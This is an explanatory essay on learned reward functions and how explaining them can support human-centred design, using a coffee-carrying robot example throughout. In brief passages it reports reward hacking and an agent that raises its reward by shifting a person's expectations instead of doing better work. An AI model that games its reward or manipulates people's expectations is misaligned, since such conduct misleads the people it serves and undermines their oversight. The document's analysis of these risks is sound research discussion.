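# Using explanations of reward functions in the human-centred design of AI systems

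## Reward functions, how they are learned, and why people would inspect them

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what an AI system does. Training pushes the system towards behaviour with higher numbers, so a mistake in the rule tends to become a mistake in the behaviour. For some tasks, a programmer can write the rule in one line. In chess, for example, it can give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody has a one-line rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, so engineers fit the function to human data, either demonstrations of the task or choices between two ways of doing it. The result is called a learned reward function. It can be wrong without anyone noticing, because the people who supplied the data usually see only the finished system at work.

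A reward explanation is any presentation meant to help a person understand what a reward function rewards, such as a list of weights or a pair of contrasting examples. Human-centred design is a way of developing systems that starts from the people affected, involves them throughout, and repeats testing and revision until the system meets their needs. Reward explanations could let those people read the system's objective and challenge it, which they normally have no chance to do.

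### A robot that carries coffee

A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions. A trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as one path of a robot arm. The reward function scores trajectories, and training searches for a policy whose trajectories score well.

In the example below, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a cluttered table, past a laptop and a person. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used this scene, first in simulation and then with a real arm. The weights and scores here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not based on the paper's results.

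A feature is a measured aspect of behaviour, and its weight says how much the reward counts it. The coffee robot has four features, each on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better. A linear reward multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products:

R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Here φ (phi) stands for the list of feature values, averaged along the path, and w for the list of weights.

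| Feature | Intended weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Upright cup | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Distance from laptop | 0.30 | 0 |
| Distance from person | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Closeness to table | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The intended weights represent what the people around the table want. The learned weights came from demonstrations in which the teachers paid little attention to the laptop. The laptop's learned weight is zero, but the other three are close to the intended weights, which come to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 when the laptop is left out and the rest are rescaled to sum to 1.

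A single zero weight is enough to change the robot's behaviour. Suppose the arm can go wide of the laptop or cut across its keyboard. Both paths score 0.9 for an upright cup and 0.6 for closeness to the table. The wide path scores 0.8 for distance from the laptop and 0.5 for distance from the person, while the short cut scores 0.1 and 0.7. Under the intended weights, the wide path has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.59. Under the learned weights, the short cut has the higher total, 0.795 to 0.735, so the robot carries hot coffee over the keyboard.

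### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng treated the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features, the same linear form as above, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

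The linear form suggests a procedure, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out its best-known version, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Guess some weights. Work out how a system would behave under them, on the assumption that good trajectories are more likely than bad ones but that people make errors. Compare how much of each feature that behaviour collects with how much the demonstrations collected. Then adjust:

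new w = old w + step size × (features in demonstrations − features in predicted behaviour)

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the reward function until the resulting policy's features match those in the demonstrations. "Maximum entropy" means that, of all the policies that match these features, the method chooses the one that adds the fewest assumptions beyond them.

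The procedure also shows how the coffee robot could have learned a weight of 0. The teachers were concentrating on keeping the cup level, and their paths passed the laptop at varying distances. If the average distance was no greater than it would have been for an arm with no reward for avoiding laptops, the bracket is already 0 at a weight of 0, so the weight does not change.

### Learning from choices

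The other main route is to show a person two trajectories, A and B, and ask which is better. The usual model of the answer is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(person picks A) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

β (beta) measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost never err. For the coffee robot, the intended weights give the wide path a reward 0.17 higher than the other path's, so with β = 10 the formula predicts that a person picks it about 85 per cent of the time. The learned weights make its reward 0.06 lower, so the prediction falls to 35 per cent. Fitting a reward to choices means adjusting the weights until the predictions agree with what people picked. A few answers about this pair of paths would therefore push the laptop's weight up from zero. Merker, Walker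 and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, recommend such questions partly because picking is less work than demonstrating.

Much of the training of language models uses the same formula, where A and B are two replies to one prompt and the learned function is called a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is an introduction to the technique. Since the formula uses only the difference between two rewards, adding 5 to every score does not change its predictions. A reward model's raw score therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading it as an absolute measure of quality.

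### Why the data leave the reward ambiguous

Many rewards explain the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the trivial case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal because nothing the system does could earn more. Doubling every weight is another case, since the best path stays the same.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far the problem goes if the supply of data is unlimited. One transformation that survives unlimited demonstrations is potential shaping. Give every situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

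R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action and γ is the discount, a number just below 1 by which later rewards count for less. The robot collects a bonus on entering a situation and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole path the terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting point, which is the same for every path that begins there. So the ranking of paths from a given start does not move, although a person who read the two functions side by side might take them for different objectives.

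Choices between trajectories leave less ambiguity about the reward function than demonstrations do in some respects. Skalse and colleagues find that, somewhat surprisingly, noisy choices carry more information than perfectly consistent ones. If people always pick the better trajectory, their choices reveal only how the trajectories rank. If they make more errors when two trajectories are close in reward, how often they choose the worse one also reveals how close the two are. This depends on people erring in the way the formula for their choices assumes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

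Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the system stays in the setting where it learned. Abbeel and Ng's method, for example, gets close to the expert's performance even if it never recovers the expert's reward. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the setting changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards may depend on the outcome of an action, a reward can fit one environment perfectly and still be practically unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in a new one. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". A policy from a method that mixes the reward up with the training conditions failed completely, but the ant could learn a new crawling gait from a reward produced by a method that separates the two.

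Giving the coffee robot four fixed features and weights that sum to 1 rules out most of these look-alikes, including the all-zero reward and doubled rewards, but leaves a simpler gap in the evidence. Merker and colleagues model this gap by giving each feature its own β, which measures how much care the teacher took over it. The demonstrations then depend on each weight only through its product with β. For the laptop, that product is zero. Perhaps the teacher was careful and the laptop does not matter (weight 0), or perhaps it matters a good deal (weight 0.30) and the teacher wasn't paying attention to it. Both explanations give the demonstrations the same probability, so more demonstrations of the same kind will not separate them. Someone has to notice the zero and ask whether the laptop matters. The laptop is an underspecified feature, meaning one that matters to people but that their teaching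 data gives too little information about.

### Why read the reward when one can watch the robot

Designers could instead watch the system act, which would catch the coffee robot's mistake if a laptop happened to be on the table during the test. But Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that a bad run is hard to diagnose, because the reward may be wrong or training may have failed to find a good policy for a sound reward. Designers can tell these problems apart by inspecting the reward directly, and they can do so before they train or deploy anything.

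Michaud and colleagues also argue that the reward function may be easier to understand than the policy. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can predict where the car will end up, because the goal is simpler than the route. Michaud and colleagues expect this gap in complexity to widen, because policies will grow more complicated as systems become more capable, while human objectives will do so slowly or not at all. Ng and Russell made a similar point in 2000, when they called the reward function a "much more parsimonious description of behavior".

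This is clearly true for the coffee robot. In the simulation by Merker and colleagues, a single path has 21 waypoints with 109 numbers each, and the policy has to produce a sensible path for every start and finish. The reward has only four weights, and a person can find the fault by seeing that the weight on distance from the laptop is 0.

It is less clear how far the argument applies beyond such cases. It rests on an analogy, and Michaud and colleagues did not test whether people understand rewards better than policies (their experiments examined the rewards themselves, in simple grid worlds and Atari games). The argument also somewhat conflates the objective a person has in mind with the function a computer fitted to data, which may be complicated even when the objective is simple. Rawat and Rust report that the route-preference function learned from Google Maps trips has 360 million parameters,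 although the task is roughly the airport problem. A learned reward can also depend on the wrong thing. In an example that Michaud and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a car learns to reward braking when the dashboard brake light is on, because in the data the light always came on when the driver braked, even though the light was never part of the driver's objective. Such errors are a reason to inspect the reward, but they may be hard to find. Inspecting the reward also does not replace watching the robot, because a policy may not follow its reward.

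Inspecting a robot's reward function can also help people teach it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) considers a person and a robot working on a task whose true reward only the person knows. The person teaches best by concentrating on what the robot has wrong, but that requires keeping track of what the robot has inferred, which may be too much for a human. If the robot displays its current reward, the person can choose the next lesson to correct what is still wrong. The coffee robot's teachers could not tell that they had taught it well enough to keep the cup upright but had taught it nothing about the laptop.

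### Where explanations fit in the design cycle

The standard description of human-centred design is Part 210 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviewed and confirmed in 2025. It covers four activities: understand and specify the context of use, specify the user requirements, produce design solutions, and evaluate them against the requirements. The team then returns to whichever activity the evaluation found to need more work. ISO uses "human-centred" where others use "user-centred" because the standard also covers people who never operate the system. Its examples are systems such as vending machines and web sites, so a team working with a learned reward function has to decide for itself how to apply the standard.

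The context of use is the combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and environment. At this stage the team may have no new reward to explain, but it often has an old one from an earlier version or a similar product. The team can usefully compare the old reward's features with what happens where the system will be used. For example, if people work on laptops at the table where the robot delivers coffee, and the old reward has no laptop feature, more training data will not add one.

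The next step is to specify requirements, which ISO says includes resolving trade-offs between different people's needs. The weights in a reward function express such trade-offs as numbers. Most people could say whether they would accept a path closer to the person to keep coffee off the keyboard, even though few could say whether the laptop's weight should be 0.30 or 0.20. An explanation can show which path a proposed set of weights would favour, so that people can accept or reject it and the team can record their answer as a requirement.

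To produce a design, the team fits the reward and trains the policy. ISO defines a prototype as any representation of a system, however limited, that people can use for analysis, design and evaluation, and even a sketch qualifies. By that definition, a learned reward with a readable explanation is a prototype that the team can inspect before the robot moves. Finding the zero in the reward takes the least effort at this stage.

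Evaluation compares the design with the requirements. ISO calls for evaluation from the user's perspective and for monitoring that continues once the system is in use. When a test goes badly, an explanation can help the team locate the fault. If the arm crosses the laptop and the explanation shows a weight of 0, the team should go back to the teaching data. If the weight is 0.30, the fault probably lies in the training or in how the robot measures distance.

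ISO argues that the cycle should be repeated because many needs emerge only during development, when a proposed solution helps people express them better. The laptop's owner may not think to list "keep coffee away from my computer" as a requirement until they see a zero beside it.

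## Deciding who inspects the reward and who may change it

The laptop's owner can object to the zero only if somebody shows it to them, and the objection matters only if somebody has the authority and means to act on it. So before a team builds an explanation, it must work out what each person needs to know about the reward and whose objections will change it. Research on pilots and their instruments offers a fairly settled method for finding out what people need to know. Deciding whose objections should prevail is harder, because people disagree about what a reward should contain even when they use the same word for it.

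### What each person needs to know

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley's widely used 1995 definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. The idea first drew attention in aviation, when cockpits became more automated and pilots had to keep track of what the aircraft was doing on its own.

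Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah adapted the three levels to AI in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (2022). In SAFE-AI, perception covers what the system did or is doing. Comprehension covers why it did so and how its behaviour relates to its goals. Most facts about a reward function belong at this level. Projection covers what the system will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to do something else.

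Sanneman and Shah recommend goal-directed task analysis for finding out who needs which facts. The team lists a person's goals, breaks them into sub-goals, and writes down the decisions each sub-goal requires. It then lists what the person must perceive, understand and predict to make each decision. This list leaves out facts that don't bear on any of the person's decisions, because surplus information can confuse people and add to their mental workload.

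Their example is a rover looking for water on another planet, with an engineer who monitors its health and a scientist who monitors its research. Both need to know which science activities the rover has planned, but their other needs differ. As the rover drives between two sites, the engineer should know the battery level (perception), the power needed to reach the next site (comprehension), and whether enough will remain to do the science there (projection).

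The same analysis for the coffee robot might involve the designer who fitted the reward, an experienced waiter as the domain expert, and the laptop's owner as the user.

| | Designer | Waiter | Laptop's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to collect more teaching data | Whether the reward omits anything important | Whether to move the laptop |
| Perceive | The four weights and the demonstrations behind them | The features the robot measures and the path it chose | Where the arm is heading |
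| Comprehend | Why the laptop's weight is 0 | Why the short cut outscored the wide path | Why the arm did not go round |
| Project | What weight would send the arm the wide way | What the robot would do at a more crowded table | Whether the arm will cross the keyboard next time |

The designer needs the demonstrations as well as the weights, to see how little the teachers' paths reveal about the laptop. For projection, the designer can work backwards from the path they want. Under the learned weights, the wide path's total reward is 0.06 lower than the short cut's. The wide path scores 0.8 for distance from the laptop and the short cut scores 0.1, so each unit of weight on this distance reduces the difference by 0.7. If the other weights stay the same, the two rewards are equal at a weight of 0.06 / 0.7, or about 0.09. Any higher weight favours the wide path, so a rough estimate of the right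 weight would be enough for this pair of paths.

The waiter wants to know why the robot should take this path and not that one. SAFE-AI adopts the view from earlier research that people who want an explanation usually have such an alternative in mind. The whole difference of 0.06 comes from the short cut keeping farther from the person, and the laptop contributes nothing. The waiter may also notice something that no weight covers, such as the need for the arm to move more slowly when a cup is filled to the brim.

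The owner needs to know that the robot will not steer round the laptop, but does not need the weights. Because the laptop has a weight of 0 in the reward function, moving it a few centimetres will not alter the arm's path. An engineer could work this out from the weights, but someone who is typing cannot be expected to. Sanneman and Shah recommend stating such predictions outright where people lack the time or skill to calculate them.

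What a person should be shown also depends on when they need it. Endsley argues in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* that situation awareness is best supported by displays of what a system is doing and about to do, while explanations mostly cover past behaviour and help people build a mental model of the system. The designer and the waiter can study the reward between trials, but when the arm is approaching, the owner would get more from a line projected on the table to show the arm's path.

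Sanneman and Shah propose also using the list of needs as a test, by freezing a simulated task at random moments and asking each person questions from the list. Scoring the answers requires correct ones to compare them with, which exist for what the reward contains but not for what it ought to contain. The method can therefore show that the waiter and the owner both understand the laptop's weight in the reward, but it cannot determine what that weight should be.

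### When the person and the robot inform each other

Sanneman and Shah (2023) used the term *Transparent Value Alignment* for their idea of showing teachers what a robot has learned, and Sanneman (2023) developed it in a doctoral thesis. The robot makes inferences about the person, who in turn uses an explanation to work out what the robot has learned so far. The coffee robot's teacher would demonstrate a path, see the zero, demonstrate a path that plainly avoids the laptop, and look again. The thesis treats SAFE-AI as part of the foundation because the robot can misread the demonstration and the teacher can misread the display.

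The thesis ends with case studies of where the approach might be useful. Sanneman studied key players in European industrial robotics and found a need for better interfaces and for robots that are easier to program. Easier programming matters here because a factory worker who spots a wrong weight in a reward gains little if only a visiting specialist can change it. For space missions, Sanneman observed how planners at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory prepared the Curiosity rover's activities on Mars. The last case is search and rescue, where people and autonomous systems would plan missions together. The thesis presents all these as future applications and does not show that reward explanations helped anyone in these settings.

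In a newer proposal, the system influences the person deliberately. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates a person's trust, expectations and satisfaction, and chooses actions partly to improve them. For example, it might slow down to regain a nervous user's trust. Part of its reward depends on the person's satisfaction, so it can earn more by changing the person's expectations instead of improving its own work. Tsoi and colleagues acknowledge that any system able to influence people for the better can also influence them for the worse, but argue that designers can build safeguards only if they model the influence openly.

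Their evidence so far is modest. Students followed instructions to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, and observers who did not know the instructions rated the robot's competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This suggests that a robot's movements affect what people think of it, but it does not show that a robot can shape what people want. The possibility still matters for reward inspection, because if a robot's behaviour has led the laptop's owner to expect coffee over the keyboard, the owner's silence is poor evidence that the reward is right.

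### How far people disagree about one value

Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested how much people differ when they define good behaviour for a machine. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, builds a separate reward for each person through a conversation:

1. The system sorts a large pool of trajectories into clusters and shows the person a typical one from each. The person explains in a few sentences whether the behaviour fits a value such as respect.
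2. A language model guesses which features the person is using and suggests others they might consider. The person confirms, rejects or revises the list, and may then reassess the examples.
3. The system finds the trajectory it is least sure about and asks the person to explain that one too. It measures uncertainty as U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities that the language model gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful".
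4. The language model, with the whole conversation as its instructions, becomes the reward function. It gives a new trajectory 1 if p₁ is larger than p₀ and 0 otherwise.

The guess in step 2 is a kind of reward explanation, offered while the person can still correct it cheaply.

In the main study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a character in a small grid world behaved respectfully. Four characters each owned an orchard, and the one being judged earned rewards by picking apples. After a conversation averaging about 16 minutes, each participant labelled the same 50 trajectories. In a smaller study, nine people were asked what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable accident.

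*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, an earlier preprint by Blair, Larson and Law (2024), lists the 12 features that the participants used to define respect. One person cared only about whether the character stayed in its own orchard. Others considered whether it took a neighbour's apples, whether it picked up rubbish before eating, or whether the neighbour had trespassed first. Three people used seven features each, and only two participants used the same set.

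| | Respect (21 people) | Driving dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on labels (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.336 | 0.460 |
| Average overlap in features | 0.357 | 0.464 |
| Personal reward from the full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Personal reward without the reflection step | 59% | 53% |
| Personal neural network, 30 examples | 59% | 79% from features, 67% from images |
| Shared neural network, everyone's examples | 48% | 77% from features, 77% from images |

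A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The overlap is the number of features two people share divided by the number that at least one of them uses. The percentages show how often each reward matched a person's own labels on trajectories kept out of training. For respect, they average the success rates on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

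For respect, the shared network did no better than guessing, although it was trained on 630 labels and each personal network on 30. Blair and colleagues read this as a sign of real differences between people, since more data should have averaged out noise. The argument is reasonable, but "21 times more data" overstates how much the shared network had to learn from. Everyone labelled the same trajectories, so pooling the labels added other people's opinions but hardly any new situations. The personal networks were not very accurate either, with a confidence interval from 53 to 65 per cent.

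In the driving study, people agreed more and pooling helped, though less consistently than Blair and colleagues suggest when they write that collective models outperformed individual ones. The shared network scored ten points higher than the personal networks when learning from images. When given a list of features, it scored two points lower, a difference well within the margin of error. Pooling seems to help when people agree and the learning problem is hard enough to need the extra examples. Personal rewards do better when people disagree and each person can supply only a few examples. The dialogue used four examples per person in the respect study and six in the driving study. With 30 examples, an ordinary network did better than the dialogue on driving.

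These were small studies of mostly young people at one university. Blair and colleagues ran the system on GPT-3.5, which newer models have long overtaken, so the dialogue would probably be more accurate today. The disagreement over labels does not depend on the language model in the same way. Blair and colleagues also did not train any agent on the resulting rewards, so we don't know whether the participants would have liked its behaviour.

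### Averaging, personal rewards and deliberation

Suppose ten people share the coffee robot's table. Eight have no laptop and are happy with the learned weights, while the two with laptops hold the intended weights. Averaging all ten people's weights gives the laptop a weight of 0.06, and the short cut wins by 0.754 to 0.740, so the robot still carries coffee over the keyboards.

That result has some merit, since each of the eight prefers the short cut by 0.06, each of the two prefers the wide path by 0.17, and 8 × 0.06 is more than 2 × 0.17. Averaging counts everyone equally, uses all the data, and produces the single reward that a shared robot needs. However, it lets many small preferences outweigh a few strong ones, and the people who lose out may never learn that anyone made a trade-off.

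With ten separate rewards on file, the team could use a different rule, such as picking the path whose lowest score is highest. The lowest score is 0.59 for the short cut (from the laptop owners) and 0.735 for the wide path (from the other eight), so the team would pick the wide path. However, this rule can let one demanding person decide for everyone else, and both rules assume that 0.06 on one person's scale means the same as 0.06 on another's. Making the weights sum to 1 imposes a common scale but does not show that people care equally about coffee. Blair and colleagues leave the choice of rule to future work and point to social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

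Their case for personal rewards does not depend on that choice. Where behaviour affects only one person, the robot can follow that person's reward. Where it affects several, separate rewards let the group see what each person would give up under each compromise. Separate rewards take time to teach, however, and they do not remove the need to compromise, since a robot reaching between two people can take only one path.

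Deliberation assumes that people may not have a settled preference to record. In the interviews after the respect study, several participants said that their definitions had grown more complex as they met awkward examples, and seven of the 21 went back to reconsider their first answers. People who talk to each other may also find options that are not on the list. The ten might agree to keep one end of the table free of laptops, which averaging their weights would not produce. But some participants revised their definitions after the language model suggested features, so whoever designs the suggestions has some influence over the result. Participants also reflected alone with a machine, so the study gives no evidence about how a group would fare.

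A team can start this discussion before it fits a reward. AIhub's *designing value aligned autonomous vehicles from moral dilemmas to conflict sensitive design* (2025) recommends that designers write scenarios in which values conflict and use them during requirements analysis to decide which value should take priority. A good scenario would include a full cup, an open laptop and a person leaning across the table. The discussion should include people who neither own nor operate the robot. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that a system perfectly aligned with its operator can still cause harm if the operator's goals clash with other people's. For example, a café that pays for fast service might be content with the short cut.

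For the coffee robot, it would be sensible to let anyone at the table see the reward and object to it. The waiter would then say whether the reward is missing a feature or has a wrong weight, and the designer would make the change and record who asked for it. If acting on an objection would make things worse for someone else, it should go back to the group, because the designer has no special knowledge of whose comfort matters more.

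### Getting access to the reward

All of this assumes that people have access to the reward, which they usually don't for commercial language models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) observe that developers treat reward models as disposable after training. They wrote in June 2025 that no major industry or nonprofit lab had openly released one, so they had to audit ten open models, mostly from smaller developers. Outsiders can learn from such models how rewards tend to go wrong, but not what a particular company's reward contains. Some training methods also adjust the language model directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model that could be released.

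Publishing the reward function would not by itself show who decided what it should favour. In the usual process, as Christian and colleagues describe it, developers write guidelines for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and paid crowdworkers interpret those guidelines when they compare replies. People who object to the reward may in fact be objecting to the guidelines. Sarkar and Faik (2026) therefore call for transparency about the alignment process as well as models and data.

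Users also seldom have a way to change what they find. *Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026) criticises the dominant approaches for concentrating on the model and treating users as passive. A company could let users report errors without releasing its reward model. For example, it could invite them to submit pairs of replies they think the reward model ranks wrongly, and publish what it did in response. This would reveal much less than full access, but it would connect the people who notice errors with those who can correct them.

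None of the works discussed above describes a project that took reward explanations through a whole design cycle, from requirements to a corrected reward and a new test, though companies may have done so without publishing it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes a trial with a real car whose learned reward scored possible paths by how closely they resembled human driving. Kenny and colleagues rebuilt the last part of the network to compute the reward from concepts such as "close to cyclist", and showed the concepts' probabilities to a safety driver on a private track.

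The car stopped for a cyclist every time, yet the cyclist concept stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed and began to engage self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis confirmed the driver's concern. The planner received no information about cyclists and had chosen paths on which the car would have hit the cyclist. Only a separate emergency system had stopped it. In a later online study, 100 people watched recordings from public roads and answered questions at all three levels of situation awareness. The explanations improved their answers about surprising events at every level, most for perception and least for projection.

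Kenny and colleagues show that people outside the design team can use an explanation to find a serious fault in a working system. They do not report that anyone corrected the reward or the planner as a result, and the driver could respond only by driving more carefully.

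## Choosing a reward function that people can read

The safety driver in the self-driving trial could see the reward's concepts only because the researchers had rebuilt part of the network to compute them. A team starting a new system can decide at the outset how readable its reward will be. It can restrict the reward to a form people can read, such as the coffee robot's four weights, or let a neural network learn whatever fits the data and explain the result afterwards.

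A readable form has a clear advantage in faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the reward function responds to, because the four weights the designer reads are the ones that train the arm. An explanation added later can be wrong about the reward because it comes from a separate analysis, such as the search in *SAFER* (2025) for safety-related features in the internal activity of a finished reward model. But readable forms limit what a reward can express. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) write in *Reward Learning with Trees* that a weighted sum has very limited expressive power, while a deep neural network is hard for people to interpret. The forms described below give up different amounts of accuracy to stay readable.

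Readability is also no guarantee that the reward is right, or even that its own author understands it.

### Experts and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them PhD students, an hour to design a reward function for a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. The goal is for the agent to be not hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and every training algorithm available to the participants could learn from it.

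Ninety-seven per cent of participants chose something more elaborate. Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward function whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout of food and water. One participant gave the agent a reward of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. Under that reward function, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink for ever. Like 83 per cent of the experts at some point, the participant had ranked the four states from best to worst without allowing for the way training adds up rewards over time.

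Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits the training method used to tune it but works badly with others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68 per cent) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. One person dropped a reward that scored 138,092 for one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. The test used standard algorithms and settings instead of the participants' own, so it shows that their rewards transferred badly, but they may still have chosen well for their own set-up. A separate experiment ranked 5,196 rewards under two values of one training setting, the discount. The rankings at 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07.

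The study used a single toy task, but designing rewards by trial and error is common practice. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. The task is also a strong case against relying on readability alone, because a reward can hardly be shorter than its four numbers. People need to see both the numbers and the behaviour they favour.

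### From a task description to weights

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a procedure for non-experts to use instead of trial and error. It produces a reward function that is a weighted sum, like the coffee robot's.

The team first lists what people want from the task, then keeps asking why each item matters until it reaches goals that matter for their own sake. In Shi and Knox's driving example, "avoid tolls" and "take fuel efficient routes" are both ways to minimise cost. The coffee robot keeps the cup level and stays clear of the laptop to prevent damage, and it stays clear of people to prevent burns.

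Next, the team finds a measurable outcome for each goal, such as the cost of a trip in dollars. For the robot, these might be the cost of laptop repairs and the number of burns. Some measures can lead to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want. Shi and Knox suggest combining several measures, so that the system can score well on all of them only by roughly doing the task.

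Repair bills and burns are poor reward terms, since the robot would have to cause accidents to learn from them. The team therefore draws a graph of what causes what and looks for cheaper substitutes. An outcome counts as covered if it is in the reward itself, or if all its direct causes are covered. Here is an invented graph for the coffee robot, with invented costs of measurement:

| Variable | Direct causes | Cost |
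|---|---|---|
| Laptop damage | Spill, distance from laptop | 20 |
| Burns | Spill, distance from person | 20 |
| Spill | Cup tilt, height above table | 5 |
| Cup tilt | None | 1 |
| Height above table | None | 1 |
| Distance from laptop | None | 1 |
| Distance from person | None | 1 |

Measuring damage and burns directly costs 40. Measuring the spill and the two distances covers both outcomes and costs 7. The lowest-cost choice, at 4, is to measure tilt, height and the two distances, which are the four features the robot already has.

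To find the lowest-cost cover in a larger graph, Shi and Knox treat each variable as a pipe whose capacity is the variable's cost. Water flows from the root causes to the outcomes that matter, and the lowest-cost cover is the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that must be closed to stop the flow. They prove that finding the cover is equivalent to finding these pipes, so standard algorithms can select the variables exactly and efficiently.

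The substitution has drawbacks that the proof does not address. A weighted sum of tilt and distance cannot express that tilt matters mostly near the laptop. It would also penalise the robot for tilting a cup with a tight lid, although nothing could spill. Shi and Knox themselves criticise rewards that encode how people think a task should be done instead of the outcome they want, and rewarding causes instead of outcomes is a partial return to such rewards.

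Finally, the team fits the weights by asking people which of two paths they prefer. Suppose someone prefers the wide path to the short cut. The wide path scores 0.7 higher for distance from the laptop and 0.2 lower for distance from the person, and the other features are equal. The answer therefore means that

0.7 × laptop weight − 0.2 × person weight ≥ 0

so the laptop's weight must be at least two-sevenths of the person's. This excludes the learned weights, with their zero for the laptop. The method then invents another pair of paths, chosen so that either answer will remove a large part of the remaining possibilities. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of terms, R the size of the starting range and ε the error the team will accept. Because of the logarithm, asking for ten times the precision adds some questions but does not multiply them by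 ten.

This efficiency depends on correct answers. A wrong answer permanently rules out the true weights, and no later answer can reveal the mistake because the method skips questions that earlier answers have settled. At the 85 per cent reliability assumed earlier for this pair of paths, ten such questions would produce at least one error about 80 per cent of the time. Later questions would be harder, because they compare paths whose scores are almost equal under the true weights. A team could allow for errors by fitting the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, but it would need to ask more questions.

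Shi and Knox proved the result about selecting terms and took the limit on the number of questions from existing optimisation methods. They report no experiment or user study, so it remains to be tested whether non-experts can list the goals, draw the graph and answer the questions.

### What nobody thought to measure

The zero beside the laptop is easy to notice because the laptop has a row in the table, but a feature that nobody measured has no row. Suppose the team forgets that distance from the laptop affects damage to it, and leaves that link out of the graph. The lowest-cost cover is then tilt, height and distance from the person, at a cost of 3. This selection is still optimal for the graph, but the reward no longer includes distance from the laptop.

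*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot whose designer never considered lava. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain detector misclassifies it in a meaningless way, which makes the reward arbitrary, so the robot might drive into it. The designer could have read every term of the reward function and still missed this fault.

Asking people about situations, such as the waiter's brim-full cup, is more likely to reveal such gaps than asking them to check the terms. The team can also show the terms it rejected beside those it chose, so that readers can challenge the selection. Adding every suggested term would make the reward function unreadable, so the team has to leave some out.

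### Reward trees

A decision tree can express combinations that a weighted sum cannot. For example, it can penalise closeness to the laptop only when the cup is tilted. Bewley and Lecue (2021), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, showed how to learn such a tree from people's choices:

1. People compare pairs of trajectories, and the method estimates a score for each whole trajectory from their choices.
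2. The method splits situations into groups with yes-or-no questions about one feature at a time, such as whether the arm is within 20 cm of the laptop. The final groups are called leaves.
3. Each leaf's reward is an average of the scores of the trajectories that passed through it, and trajectories that spent longer there count for more.
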